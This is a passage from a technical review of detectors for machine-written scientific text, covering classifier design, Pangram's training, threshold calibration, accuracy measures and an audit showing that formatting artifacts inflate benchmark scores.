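On some data, a simple classifier trained on word occurrences is nearly as good as a fine-tuned language model. Estevanell-Valladares and colleagues recorded which words occurred in each abstract, using a list of over two million slots, and trained a "passive-aggressive" classifier on the result. This kind of classifier keeps its weights unchanged when its answer is correct by a wide enough margin and otherwise changes them sharply. Its F1 on abstracts by GPT-4.1 was 0.972, against 0.974 for the best fine-tuned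 model they tried. Their test set probably held only 300 to 400 abstracts, so the difference is about one abstract.

The results on DAGPap22 were very different. The organisers' benchmark, logistic regression on word counts weighted towards rare words, reached 0.820, while Glazkova and Glazkov reached 0.992 with fine-tuned models. The difference between the two datasets is probably due to how varied their machine-written text was. GPT-4.1 wrote every machine abstract in the first set from one kind of prompt, and the words that a single model uses unusually often can be enough to identify it. The machine excerpts in DAGPap22 came from several quite different tools that shared no characteristic vocabulary.

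Fine-tuned detectors may rely on vocabulary more than their complexity suggests. Nakajima and Mizuno trained a word-frequency detector as a check, and it failed in the same cases as RoBERTa when the language model generating the text changed.

### Smaller, larger and combined models

The best fine-tuned model in the GPT-4.1 study was DistilBERT, a compressed relative of RoBERTa with half as many layers, trained using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Estevanell-Valladares and colleagues found this combination with a program that compared 44 training set-ups across 13 language models on a single graphics card.

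LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged. For a weight matrix *W*, it trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, and the model then uses *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 768 rows and 768 columns, it holds 589,824 weights. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, together they hold 12,288 weights, about 2% as many. Training so few weights takes less memory and makes the model less able to memorise a small training set.

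LoRA also makes it practical to train much larger models. Pangram has released two detectors for research, both trained on the same 60,000 texts. One is based on RoBERTa-large, which has 355 million weights, and the other on Llama-3.2-3B, a text-generating model from Meta with 3 billion. For the Llama model, Pangram used a form of LoRA that also stores the frozen weights at reduced precision. On the kinds of text in the training set (news, stories, reviews and educational web pages), the two were almost equally good at telling fully human from fully machine-written text. On emails, which were not in the training set, RoBERTa-large missed 6.8% of the machine-written texts and Llama missed 0.4%, and both had a false positive rate of 0.1%.

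This supports using larger models where submissions may differ from the training data, but the detectors differ in more than size. The Llama detector accepts 1,024 tokens, compared with 512 for RoBERTa, and Meta had trained the underlying Llama model on different text. Neither the training data nor the test data included scientific papers.

An ensemble runs several detectors and combines their outputs. Glazkova and Glazkov used RoBERTa, DeBERTa (a later encoder that treats a word's position separately from its meaning) and SciBERT (an encoder trained on scientific papers). They fine-tuned three copies of each from different random starting points and averaged the copies' probabilities. They then chose the label that at least two of the three kinds of model predicted.

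An ensemble helps if its models make different mistakes, but it takes as much computation as running all of them, in this case nine. It is hard to say how much the ensemble helped here, because the organisers' stronger benchmark already had an F1 of 0.983, and the team measured its single models by cross-validation on the training set, while the ensemble's F1 of 0.992 comes from the official test.

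SciBERT's F1 rose from 0.954 with 128-token inputs to 0.970 with 256 tokens and 0.975 with 512. The average excerpt is about 220 tokens long, so the 128-token limit split most of them into pieces. At that limit, RoBERTa-large scored 0.957 and DeBERTa 0.972. SciBERT therefore almost matched RoBERTa-large, a model three times its size, but its pretraining on scientific text gave it no clear advantage.

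The training set had twice as many machine excerpts as human ones. Repeating human excerpts until the numbers matched raised SciBERT's score to 0.981. Removing machine excerpts lowered it to 0.962, presumably because the model had fewer examples to learn from.

A chatbot can also be asked to classify papers without further training. In 2025, Estevanell-Valladares and colleagues asked several language models to label each abstract "human" or "machine", and the best were right about 49% of the time, no better than chance. Qwen3-235B called nearly every machine abstract human. Results had improved by late 2026, when *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* reported that leading models rarely mistake a fully human document for AI. Their accuracy at judging who had written the prose and who had supplied the ideas had a correlation of 0.94 with their general ability.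 Prompting needs no labelled papers or retraining, so it may become a serious alternative for anyone without a machine-learning team.

### Marking the machine-written passages

All the detectors so far give one result for the whole text. An editor would also want to know which paragraphs of a paper are suspicious.

The technical change is small because the encoder already produces a vector for every token. The builder applies the classification layer to each of those vectors instead of to the summary. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2024) did this in *Utilizing an Ensemble Model with Anomalous Label Smoothing* for DAGPap24, the Elsevier competition with a label on every word, and came second with an F1 of 0.994.

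Zhao and colleagues got much of their improvement from splitting the papers correctly. Lengths in the competition data are given in words, but encoders have a token limit, so a piece with an acceptable number of words could exceed that limit and lose its end. DeBERTa in its basic form scored 0.897 on the development data. It reached 0.992 after they limited pieces to 500 tokens and smoothed the labels, and a related model reached 0.989 with the new splitting alone.

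The team then smoothed the labels. If a handful of tokens in the middle of a human passage were labelled "ChatGPT", the team gave them the label of their neighbours. They applied this to runs shorter than 10, 20 or 30 tokens, because 99.5% of the runs in the training data were longer than 20. The rule suits this dataset, which Elsevier built with long altered segments. In a real manuscript, it could remove the "ChatGPT" label from a single short sentence that an author had pasted from a chatbot.

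Yin and Wang replaced this clean-up with a conditional random field (CRF), which learns which sequences of labels are plausible. Their detector, Sci-SpanDet, starts from SciBERT and labels each token as the beginning of a machine-written span, the inside of one, or human. The CRF scores the whole sequence of labels together and rules out impossible sequences, such as an "inside" straight after a "human". Another component estimates the probability that a span starts or ends at each token. Sci-SpanDet adds up the evidence for each candidate span, and where two overlap too much, it keeps the one with the higher score.

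Sci-SpanDet's vector for a paragraph also combines the paragraph itself with its neighbours and its section, since a methods section reads differently from a discussion whoever wrote it. The best mixture gave the paragraph a weight of about 0.75 and its neighbours 0.15. Because it uses the section, Sci-SpanDet depends on correct section labels, which Yin and Wang acknowledge as a weakness.

On its own dataset, Sci-SpanDet found machine-written spans with an F1 of 0.744, compared with 0.684 for the best earlier method. It scored 0.802 at deciding whether text was machine-written, compared with 0.555 for a fine-tuned RoBERTa. Lower scores than in DAGPap24 are to be expected because the machine's changes in this dataset can affect less than a tenth of a text.

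The reason for RoBERTa's low score is less clear. When Yin and Wang removed the parts of Sci-SpanDet one at a time, its F1 never fell below 0.779, so no single part explains a gap of 25 points. RoBERTa was at a disadvantage because it had to give a single label to a text written partly by a person and partly by a machine.

Judging each sentence separately is simpler, but many sentences hold too little evidence. *SenFlow* (2026) gives the example of a news report in which the machine-written sentences merely describe routine court procedure. The SenFlow detector labels all the sentences of a document jointly, so it can use context to identify such sentences, but it can misplace the edges of a machine-written passage. In another report, the machine had written sentences 2, 3 and 10. The competing detector SenDetEX found none of them, while SenFlow found 3 and 10 but missed 2 and wrongly marked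 4 to 6. An editor should therefore treat the edges of a highlighted passage as approximate.

### Scoring a whole paper

A paper of 7,000 words is about 10,000 tokens long, or 20 windows of 512, and there are several ways to combine their scores.

Taking the highest score among a paper's windows would catch a single machine-written paragraph, but it raises the chance of a false alarm. If each window has a false positive rate of 1% and the errors are independent, a human-written paper of 20 windows has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. Windows by the same author aren't independent, so the true figure may differ. Averaging the scores avoids this problem but hides one machine-written section among many human ones. Using the share of flagged windows is a compromise between the two.

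Pangram's software returns a list of windows, each with its position, label, score and confidence level, and its customers apply their own rules. NeurIPS counts windows that score above 0.75. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) counts every window not labeled "Human Written", and describes a book as containing substantial AI text if these make up more than 25% of its windows.

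The choice can change the verdict even when the detector's output is the same. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), the company's description of that version, classes a score up to 0.25 as human and a score from 0.25 to 0.75 as light or moderate AI assistance. Suppose that two of a paper's 20 windows score 0.8, four score 0.4 and the rest are close to zero. The NeurIPS rule counts only the two highest windows, so the paper's score is 10%. The rule for books also counts the four that score 0.4, so the score is 30%, which is "substantial".

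Where a classifier divides a long paper can also affect the result. Two days after releasing version 3.3, Pangram changed how it divides documents longer than 450 words, without changing the underlying model. A paper checked before and after that update could have received different scores. Version 3.2 sometimes labelled the later parts of long machine-written documents as human, and version 3.3 does so less often.

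Some windows contain no prose. Masrour and colleagues warn that reference lists, tables of contents, bullet points and dense equations produce more false positives than other text, and that extracting text from a PDF can introduce artefacts. They recommend a Word file or plain text without headers and footers. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that Pangram excludes reference sections from the scope of the later version 4.1. An editor who uploads a complete PDF is therefore going against the manufacturer's advice, and should at least check whether the flagged windows fall in the bibliography.

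### Training at commercial scale

In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, Emi and Spero (2024) explain how Pangram trained an early version of its detector. They credit the detector's accuracy mainly to the data and the training method.

The training data started with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier. Over half were product and business reviews, 7 million were books and 3 million were scientific papers. The machine-written examples were "mirrors", texts that a language model writes to match particular human ones in topic and length. To mirror an essay, the model suggests a title for the original, then writes a new essay of the same length under that title. Sometimes the prompt also includes the original's opening sentences, which pulls the model towards the author's style and makes the pair harder to tell apart. The academic datasets pair human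 and machine abstracts in a similar way, but mirrors cover many kinds of writing.

Generating a mirror for every document would have been far too expensive and wouldn't have helped much. When Emi and Spero trained on random samples of increasing size, accuracy levelled off at around 40,000 examples of each kind of text and never passed 98%. They suspect that most examples are too easy. The detector soon classifies nearly all of them correctly and with confidence, so the loss is close to zero and the weights barely move.

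Their solution, hard negative mining, is to look for examples that the detector gets wrong:

1. Train a detector on 360,000 texts, human documents and their mirrors.
2. Run it on the large pool of human documents and collect those it wrongly flags, up to 10,000 for each kind of text.
3. Generate a mirror for each of these, and add both to the training set.
4. Train again, and repeat until the detector stops improving.

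The mirrors in step 3 are essential. If the builders added only the wrongly flagged human texts, the detector could learn to label anything similar as human and start to miss machine text on the same subjects.

On human documents kept out of this process, the false positive rate fell from 2.29% to 0.02%. For scientific papers, it fell from 1.54% to 0.04%. These figures cover only false positives, so it's unclear from them whether the detector became worse at catching machine text. The report is also inconsistent in places. Emi and Spero kept emails out of training to test the detector on unfamiliar text, and they give the false positive rate for emails as 0.00% in one passage and 0.8% in another.

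Emi and Spero describe the product's network only as "a slightly modified transformer-style architecture", a category that includes RoBERTa, Llama and nearly all other current language models. They don't give the network's size or explain the modification. They list the models that generated their test texts, but not the ones that generated the mirrors for training, and they print only a few sample prompts.

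Even less information is available about newer versions. Since version 3, the detector has been based on EditLens, a method for grading how heavily a language model has edited a text. Pangram has published the method and the two research models, but its detector beats both in the company's tests, and outsiders can't tell how much of the difference comes from more data, a larger network or something else.

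In May 2026 Pangram updated its detector because it was labelling text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human. The update presumably required new training examples, but the "Model Training" entry in the accompanying description is "No change from Pangram 3.2". Pangram withdrew version 3.3.2 on 30 September 2026, after Nakajima and Mizuno had tested it on their abstracts, so other researchers can no longer repeat that test.

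## Measuring accuracy and checking what it rests on

A detector's threshold determines how many human authors it wrongly flags, so a careful builder first chooses an acceptable false positive rate and then looks for the threshold that produces it.

### Setting the threshold

Nakajima and Mizuno ran each of their detectors on 5,000 human-written abstracts that it had not trained on, and set the threshold at the score that 50 of them exceeded, which gives a false positive rate of 1% on these abstracts. To get a rate of 0.5%, they raised the threshold until only 25 abstracts exceeded it. This step, called calibration, uses no machine-written text. They then measured the true positive rate by running each detector on machine-written abstracts and counting how many exceeded the threshold.

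The 1% is an estimate. A different 5,000 abstracts from the same journal would have given a slightly different threshold, and with 50 abstracts above it, the true rate is probably between 0.7% and 1.3%. With only 500 human abstracts, the threshold would depend on just five of them, and the true rate could easily be 2%.

A bigger risk is that the threshold may not give the same false positive rate on other texts. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025) reports a test of GLTR, an older zero-shot detector that uses how highly a language model ranks each word of a text. The researchers calibrated it on peer reviews from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, to give a false positive rate of 1%. In the comparison with GPT's reviews, the actual rate was 3.8% on the full set of ICLR reviews and 10.6% on reviews from NeurIPS. Binoculars was much closer to the target, at 2.2% and 0.9%. So a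 journal that wants a 1% rate should calibrate on its own old submissions, and even then it should check the rate on a second batch.

Detectors that are used together also have to be calibrated together. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 detectors, one for each language model, and flagged an abstract if any of them did. They set each detector's threshold for a 1% false positive rate, but the detectors made mistakes on partly different abstracts, so together they flagged 11.9% of the human-written ones. Nakajima and Mizuno then converted each score to a percentile among that detector's calibration scores, took the highest of the 23 percentiles as the combined score, and calibrated the threshold for that score. This lowered the false positive rate to 1.1%.

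Some studies skip calibration and choose the threshold on the test texts themselves, as Gao and colleagues did with their 1.46%. To put detectors with very different scores on a common scale, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory*, gave each of 14 detectors the threshold that maximised the Youden index, which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. This is a bad rule for an editor because it treats a false flag and a miss as equally serious. An editor following it would choose a threshold that catches 90% of machine texts and flags 20% of human ones (an index of 0.70) over one that catches 60% and flags 1% (0.59).

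Customers of a commercial detector often have less control over how many papers it flags than its range of scores suggests. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tried several thresholds on 336 published abstracts from 2023 to 2025. Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 reduced the share that Pangram flagged only from 15.8% to 14.9%, and the share that GPTZero flagged from 10.1% to 8.6%. Evidently few abstracts scored between 0.4 and 0.6, so moving the threshold within that range made little difference.

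### Accuracy, F1 and AUC

Accuracy is the share of all texts that the detector labels correctly. In the invented journal, the detector correctly labelled 792 of the 800 human-written submissions and 180 of the 200 machine-written ones, so its accuracy was 97.2%. Accuracy depends heavily on the mix of human-written and machine-written texts. If only 10 of 1,000 submissions are machine-written, a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate.

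F1 leaves out the human-written texts that the detector correctly passes:

F1 = 2 × true positives ÷ (2 × true positives + false positives + misses).

For the journal this is 360 ÷ 388, or 0.928. The same formula with the two labels swapped, so that a human-written text labelled "human" counts as the success, gives 1,584 ÷ 1,612, or 0.983. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two, here 0.955.

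On a test set that is half human-written and half machine-written, a macro-F1 of 0.333 usually means that the detector no longer distinguishes the two kinds of text. A detector that gives every text the same label gets an F1 of 0.667 for that label and 0 for the other, which average to 0.333.

Accuracy and F1 describe the detector at one threshold, while the area under the curve (AUC) summarizes its performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold is lowered. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen machine-written text scores higher than a randomly chosen human-written one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

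An editor can use only the far left of that curve, where false positives are rare, and that part contributes almost nothing to the AUC. Suppose that 5 of 100 human abstracts score higher than every machine-written one, and the other 95 score lower than all of them. The AUC is 0.95, but a threshold that flags at most one human abstract has to be above every machine-written abstract's score, so the detector catches none of them. False positive rates from 0 to 1% cover only a hundredth of the curve's width, so a detector that caught no machine text in that range and all of it beyond would still have an AUC of 0.99.

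Real detectors come close to this. The first row below is from Nakajima and Mizuno's test of RADAR, a classifier trained in competition with a paraphrasing program. The other rows are from *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (2024), which used machine-written texts generated from simple prompts like those an ordinary user might type. LogRank is a zero-shot detector that, like GLTR, uses the rank of each word.

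| Detector | Machine-written text | AUC | Caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | PNAS abstracts rewritten by Llama 4 Maverick | 0.898 | 17% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Texts by GPT-4o | 0.892 | 35% |
| Binoculars | Texts by GPT-4o | 0.868 | 47% |
| Binoculars | Texts by Llama 3 | 0.950 | 66% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Texts by Llama 3 | 0.947 | 68% |
| LogRank | Texts by Llama 3 | 0.782 | 3% |

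On GPT-4o's texts, Fast-DetectGPT has the higher AUC, but Binoculars detects a third more at the threshold an editor would use, so an editor who chose by AUC would pick the worse detector.

A detector can also have a good AUC even if its seller hasn't chosen the best threshold. Karr and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of 306 abstracts published between 2013 and 2015, and compared the results with the originals. Pangram's AUC was 0.98. At a threshold of 0.50 it flagged none of the originals and 64% of the edited versions, so it gave most of the remaining 36% higher scores than the originals but didn't flag them. Whether it should flag text that a model has only edited is a separate question that depends on the journal's policy.

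All of these measures are averages, and they count every test text equally. Zhao, Chen and colleagues borrowed a method from educational testing to see what the averages conceal. It treats each text as an exam question and each detector as a candidate. In its simplest form, the chance that a detector classifies a text correctly is

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))),

where *θ* is the detector's ability, *b* is the text's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the text separates strong detectors from weak ones. They fitted a version with five kinds of ability to 32,000 texts, a quarter of which were arXiv abstracts or machine continuations of them. A subset of 2,088 texts was enough to reproduce most of the comparisons between detectors. The other 94% added little, which is a reason not to be impressed by a benchmark's size alone. Detectors also differed in which subjects they handled well, and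 a single ranking hides that.

### What a clean record proves

At the usual threshold of 0.50, neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the 306 original abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but their true false positive rates could still be above zero. If a detector's true rate were 1%, it would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁶) of flagging none of the 306, so a rate near 1% is just about compatible with this result. At a true rate of 0.5%, the chance would be 22%, which makes that rate entirely compatible with it.

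If a test on *n* human texts produces no false flags, the true rate of false flags could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. For 306 abstracts, this limit is 0.98%. The test covered four fields, and for the 74 theology abstracts alone, the limit is about 4%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a builder needs to test about 3,000 human texts with no false flags.

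Nakajima and Mizuno's test of Pangram came closer to that standard. Pangram flagged one of their 5,000 human abstracts, a rate of 0.02%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0005% to 0.11%. A journal that receives 10,000 human-written abstracts of the same kind should therefore expect between 0 and 11 wrongful flags. The interval covers only random sampling variation among PNAS abstracts from 2009 to 2018. It doesn't account for authors who write differently, or for the possibility that Pangram had trained on some of those abstracts.

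### The scores that builders report

The highest scores come from tests in which the training and test texts are nearly the same. Liu and colleagues report that their detector, CheckGPT, was more than 99.9% accurate on GPABench2's abstracts generated from titles, at least 99.5% accurate on completed abstracts, and between 99.3% and 99.7% accurate on polished ones. CheckGPT leaves RoBERTa-large unchanged and trains a small network of about 4 million weights on its output. For each combination of field, task and prompt, they trained a separate detector on 80,000 abstracts and tested it on 20,000 more from the same combination.

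These measurements are fair, but the detector only had to recognise one version of ChatGPT answering one prompt in one field. Liu and colleagues gave the 2023 version of GPTZero 300 abstracts per field, all generated from titles. It caught 25% of them in physics, 30% in computer science and 72% in the humanities and social sciences. GPTZero had not been trained for this narrow task, which probably explains part of the gap between its results and the detector's.

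The competition *SemEval-2024 Task 8* was a harder test. Teams trained their detectors on Wikipedia articles, how-to guides, Reddit posts, arXiv abstracts and peer reviews, but the organisers tested them on 34,272 texts in the style of student essays. Some of the machine-written essays came from GPT-4, whose output was not in the training data. Of 125 teams, only 15 beat the organisers' own detector, which was right 88.5% of the time. The winning team, Genaios, reached 96.9% accuracy with a classifier trained on the probabilities that four Llama 2 models gave each token.

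The figure often given for the winner, including by Voznyuk and Grabovoy, is 97.5%. It belongs to an entry that the organisers listed as unofficial because the team had submitted its file under the wrong name. The official winner had an accuracy of nearly 97%, a difference that hardly matters. More importantly, its published precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 4.4% of the human essays. Another team caught every machine-written essay but also flagged about 63% of the human ones.

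That test set contained no scientific text, so the winner's score is weak evidence of how well it would detect machine-written papers. The successor competition, COLING-2025, was even harder, and its best macro-F1 in English was 0.831.

In the third much-quoted result, Estevanell-Valladares and colleagues call their two best detectors' performance on GPT-4.1's abstracts near-perfect. They take this as a sign that shallow patterns of vocabulary or style still separate human from machine writing. As with GPABench2, one model wrote all the machine text, so the result gives little evidence of how well the detectors would work on text from other models.

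### A classifier that ignores the words

Detection scores on several benchmarks have stayed close to perfect even though generators have improved every year, which should have made their output harder to detect. An audit that Voznyuk and Grabovoy published in October 2026 explains part of this. They took ten scientific subsets from six benchmarks and kept only machine texts that a model had written from scratch.

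Their first tool, the "surface probe", is a deliberately crude logistic regression with 27 features, none of which depends on which words a text contains. The features include the length of the text, its average word and sentence length, how often it repeats a word, and how often it uses each punctuation mark, digits and capital letters. Four features describe only formatting: line breaks, runs of spaces, curly quotation marks and long dashes. If the probe does well on a benchmark, a detector can do well on it without using any information about which words the texts contain.

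The probe did very well, with macro-F1 ranging from 0.833 to 0.997. Voznyuk and Grabovoy then normalised the texts by replacing line breaks and repeated spaces with single spaces and converting quotation marks and dashes to their plain forms. The table gives the probe's macro-F1 before and after normalisation and, for comparison, the AUC of the four formatting features on their own and the score of a classifier that counts words.

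| Subset | Probe, raw text | Probe, normalised text | Formatting alone (AUC) | Word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2024, arXiv | 0.997 | 0.729 | 0.997 | 0.880 |
| M4, arXiv | 0.995 | 0.746 | 0.996 | 0.917 |
| COLING-2025, arXiv | 0.951 | 0.752 | 0.943 | 0.916 |
| M4, peer reviews | 0.959 | 0.954 | 0.822 | 0.998 |
| SemEval-2024, peer reviews | 0.941 | 0.914 | 0.709 | 0.947 |
| COLING-2025, peer reviews | 0.854 | 0.839 | 0.708 | 0.967 |
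| IDMGSP, introductions | 0.907 | 0.888 | 0.785 | 0.961 |
| GPABench2, computer science | 0.940 | 0.938 | 0.547 | 0.999 |
| GPABench2, physics | 0.935 | 0.934 | 0.524 | 0.999 |
| CHEAT | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.519 | 0.992 |

The three arXiv subsets stand out. Normalising them costs the probe 0.20 to 0.27, and the other seven lose almost nothing.

The cause is formatting. The human abstracts kept the line breaks of their source, with a median line length of 76 characters, a convention from when screens were 80 characters wide. The machine abstracts came straight from the language models, mostly as one unbroken block. In the SemEval-2024 arXiv subset, every human abstract contains a double space, but only 2.0% of the machine abstracts do. Searching for a double space therefore separates the two classes with 99% accuracy. COLING-2025 removed the double spaces but not the line breaks, which still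 occur in 91% of the human abstracts and 26% of the machine ones.

GPABench2 and CHEAT have no such defect. Formatting barely separates their human and machine-written texts, with an AUC just above 0.5, but counting words separates them almost perfectly. Voznyuk and Grabovoy trace the word-counting probe's success to the length of the words, which cleaning up the formatting would not change. This is a real difference in style between ChatGPT and human scientists, not an accident of file handling, so it is a legitimate basis for detection. It may not last, since another model could use shorter words.

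The audit therefore casts the most doubt on the scores of detectors trained and tested on the arXiv parts of M4 and its successors. CheckGPT's 99.9% score doesn't come from line breaks, and the audit didn't cover the GPT-4.1 pairs.

Voznyuk and Grabovoy also compare the probe with the competition winners, but they trained and tested it on arXiv abstracts, while the SemEval systems had to classify essays, which makes the comparison weaker than it looks. Their fine-tuned DeBERTa is also a weak baseline. It scored 0.781 on the computer science part of GPABench2, where simple word counts reach 0.999, so a better-trained model would surely have done better.

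### Re-wrapping the text

The probe shows that the data contain a shortcut, but not whether any detector uses it. To test this, Voznyuk and Grabovoy changed the formatting of machine-written texts without changing the words.

They first measured the formatting of the human texts in a subset: line length and the frequency of double spaces after sentences, curly quotation marks and long dashes. Then they took 500 machine-written texts and replaced their formatting with that of the human texts. A program checked that every letter and digit was still in its place. If a detector changes its answer after this, the change must come from the formatting.

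A detector's scores might still change under any edit, so the audit includes a placebo, a second version of each text that goes through the same process but gets the typical formatting of the machine texts. Voznyuk and Grabovoy subtract the placebo's effect on the scores from the effect of the human formatting.

They report the outcome in two ways, which are easy to confuse:

- The share of correct decisions reversed. This covers only the machine texts that the detector had originally caught, and counts how many it labels "human" after re-wrapping, minus the share that the placebo reverses.
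- The mean drop in score. This covers all 500 machine texts, whether or not the detector had caught them, and needs no threshold. Because the original score cancels out in the subtraction, it is simply the average score of the placebo version minus the average score of the human-formatted version.

The audit tested three public detectors that had not been trained on these benchmarks: the GPT-2 Output Detector, RADAR, and one built on HC3, a collection of answers by people and by ChatGPT. The ranges below cover the three arXiv subsets and come from the audit's table of artifact reliance, which lists both measures for every detector and subset.

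| Detector | Machine abstracts caught before the edit | Correct decisions reversed | Mean drop in score (scale 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HC3 detector | 32% to 44% | 42% to 58% | 0.20 to 0.27 |
| GPT-2 Output Detector | 38% to 51% | 23% to 35% | 0.12 to 0.14 |
| RADAR | 23% to 33% | 5% to 18% | −0.02 to 0.01 |

Re-wrapping reverses 42% to 58% of the HC3 detector's correct decisions. The abstract of Voznyuk and Grabovoy's paper gives this share as 20% to 27%, but those figures are the detector's mean drop in score.

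The mean drop is a safer measure than the share reversed for comparing detectors, because the share reversed covers only the machine texts a detector had caught. On M4's arXiv abstracts, the HC3 detector had caught only 183 of 500. Those 183 are not a random sample, since a weak detector tends to catch the texts with the most machine-like formatting, and their scores can drop the most. RADAR's results show the effect of this selection. Some of its correct decisions flip, but its average score over all 500 texts doesn't change, and Voznyuk and Grabovoy conclude that it doesn't rely on formatting.

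The most convincing evidence comes from IDMGSP, which has the opposite formatting pattern: 24% of the machine-written introductions contain line breaks and none of the human ones do. If the HC3 detector treated line breaks as a sign of a human author, the effect should change direction on IDMGSP, and it did. The placebo, which now added the line breaks, reversed 41.8% of correct decisions, while the human formatting reversed 7.9%. There was no effect on CHEAT, where the two classes are formatted alike.

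Almost all the errors were machine-written texts mistaken for human ones. Giving human texts machine formatting changed no more than 2% of any detector's correct decisions. Stray line breaks can therefore hide a machine-written abstract from an editor, but their absence is unlikely to get an honest author flagged, at least by these three detectors.

### The tokenizer, and training on clean text

A detector can use the shortcut only if its tokenizer preserves line breaks and repeated spaces. RoBERTa's tokenizer preserves them, but the tokenizer in DeBERTa-v3, the version used in the audit, merges repeated spaces and drops line breaks, so an abstract produces the same tokens whether or not its lines are wrapped.

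Voznyuk and Grabovoy fine-tuned both models on each subset. On the three arXiv subsets, RoBERTa scored between 0.995 and 0.997 and DeBERTa between 0.687 and 0.773. This gap is weak evidence that RoBERTa is the better detector, because it mostly reflects which model had access to line breaks. RoBERTa's scores are about the same as the surface probe's with its formatting features, and DeBERTa's are about the same as the probe's when those features are useless.

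RoBERTa's advantage disappeared without the line breaks. When trained on raw arXiv abstracts, the same detectors had learned to look for very little besides line breaks. They scored 0.333 on all four benchmarks that lacked this cue, which is the score for giving every text the same label.

Voznyuk and Grabovoy report in their text, though not in a table, that normalising the training texts raised the average score of the arXiv-trained detectors on those four benchmarks from 0.333 to 0.652. The gain was largest for COLING-2025, whose abstracts come from the most varied set of generators, and smallest for M4. Scores on the arXiv subsets fell by 0.225, but the lost points had never measured anything useful.

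Over all ten subsets, the change is smaller. According to the audit's table of fine-tuned detectors, normalising lowered RoBERTa's average score on its own benchmark from 0.981 to 0.907 and raised it on the others from 0.662 to 0.692. DeBERTa's results barely changed, as expected for a model that couldn't detect the difference between the original and normalised text.

Voznyuk and Grabovoy tried a more elaborate remedy, giving less weight in training to texts that the surface probe already classified with confidence, but it failed. On the arXiv subsets, the probe did so for nearly every text, so almost no training signal remained. On one of those subsets, the detector went back to giving every text the same label.

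The results in the other direction are harder to interpret. CheckGPT, trained on the clean abstracts of GPABench2, had an F1 of 0.995 on M4's arXiv abstracts without further training. This suggests that wording alone can be enough to identify machine-written text, at least text by ChatGPT, which Liu and colleagues built CheckGPT to detect. But the HC3 detector, which had not trained on M4 either, still classified text with wrapped lines as human. Line breaks may have helped CheckGPT too, and nobody seems to have re-wrapped the texts to check.

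### What the audit leaves open

Voznyuk and Grabovoy tested whether benchmarks with an easy shortcut produce detectors that fail elsewhere, and found no such relationship. Across the ten subsets, the probe's score correlated strongly with how much the HC3 detector relied on formatting (rank correlation 0.94), but not with the drop in performance on other benchmarks (−0.16, indistinguishable from zero).

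This finding can be reconciled with the drop to 0.333, because a formatting shortcut is only one of many ways a detector can fail on new texts. Detectors trained on the computer science part of GPABench2, which has no formatting cue, still averaged only about 0.73 on the other subsets. Ten subsets are also very few for a correlation, as Voznyuk and Grabovoy acknowledge, and the analysis could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

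The audit is also limited to English text written from scratch. None of the three public detectors is a current commercial product, so it is unknown whether Pangram or GPTZero would react to re-wrapping. The edits change spaces and punctuation but not, for example, numbered lists or paragraph breaks. The RAID paper, which introduced a general benchmark for detectors, had earlier reported similar traces in its own data and described the effect as small. The arXiv subsets may be unusually bad, but anyone who pairs downloaded human text with fresh output from a language model could make the same mistake.

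### Checks before a detector goes into use

Most of the problems above are cheap to find. A builder with a labelled dataset and a few thousand recent human manuscripts could run these checks in order:

1. Train a logistic regression on surface features before training anything larger. On clean data, the formatting features alone should have an AUC close to 0.5. If they don't, look at the strongest feature and find out which step of the collection produced it.
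2. Normalise both classes with one program, and run the same program on every manuscript that the detector will later score. It should change how a character is written, not how often an author uses it. Nakajima and Mizuno turned long dashes into double hyphens but kept their number, since GPT-5 added dashes to 13 of 40 abstracts in a sample they inspected and Llama 4 Maverick to none.
3. Feed a raw text and its normalised version to the tokenizer. If the tokens are identical, the detector can't see the formatting, and its score isn't comparable with that of a detector that can.
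4. Re-wrap some machine-written test texts, with a placebo, and publish the mean drop in score next to the true positive rate. A detector that catches almost nothing has little score to lose and will look robust.
5. Calibrate the threshold on human manuscripts from the journal or conference that will use it, and measure the false positive rate on a second batch. Report the number of texts and the confidence interval, separately for each field.
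6. Test the detector, at that same threshold, on a dataset that somebody else built with other generators. None of the earlier checks can predict the result.

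## Testing on newer language models and other fields

An editor seldom knows which language model an author used, and that model may have come out after the detector's last update. To measure how much this matters, Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 language models rewrite 4,000 PNAS abstracts. The abstracts were all from before ChatGPT, with equal numbers from the health, life, physical and social sciences. The models date from June 2023 to August 2026, and 14 are from OpenAI, four from Meta and five from Alibaba. Every detector had a threshold that flags 1% of human abstracts, so the detectors differ mainly in the share of rewrites they catch.

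### One release behind

Detectors trained on rewrites by the same model whose text they were tested on caught a median of 99.9% of that text across the 23 models. When the training data also included rewrites by all of the same company's earlier models, the median was 99.3%. Both methods need examples of the newest model's writing, but a journal may receive papers written with a new model before anyone has collected such examples.

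Nakajima and Mizuno therefore also trained detectors only on a company's earlier models. For 18 of the 20 models that had a predecessor in the study, these detectors caught at least 85.5% of the rewrites, with a median catch rate of 95.4%. They caught only 26.6% for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, which Meta released for download in August 2026. Nothing in the earlier results suggested that detection would fail on Muse-Glimmer. Meta's previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, also had a new architecture, yet a detector trained on its predecessors caught 99.2% of its rewrites.

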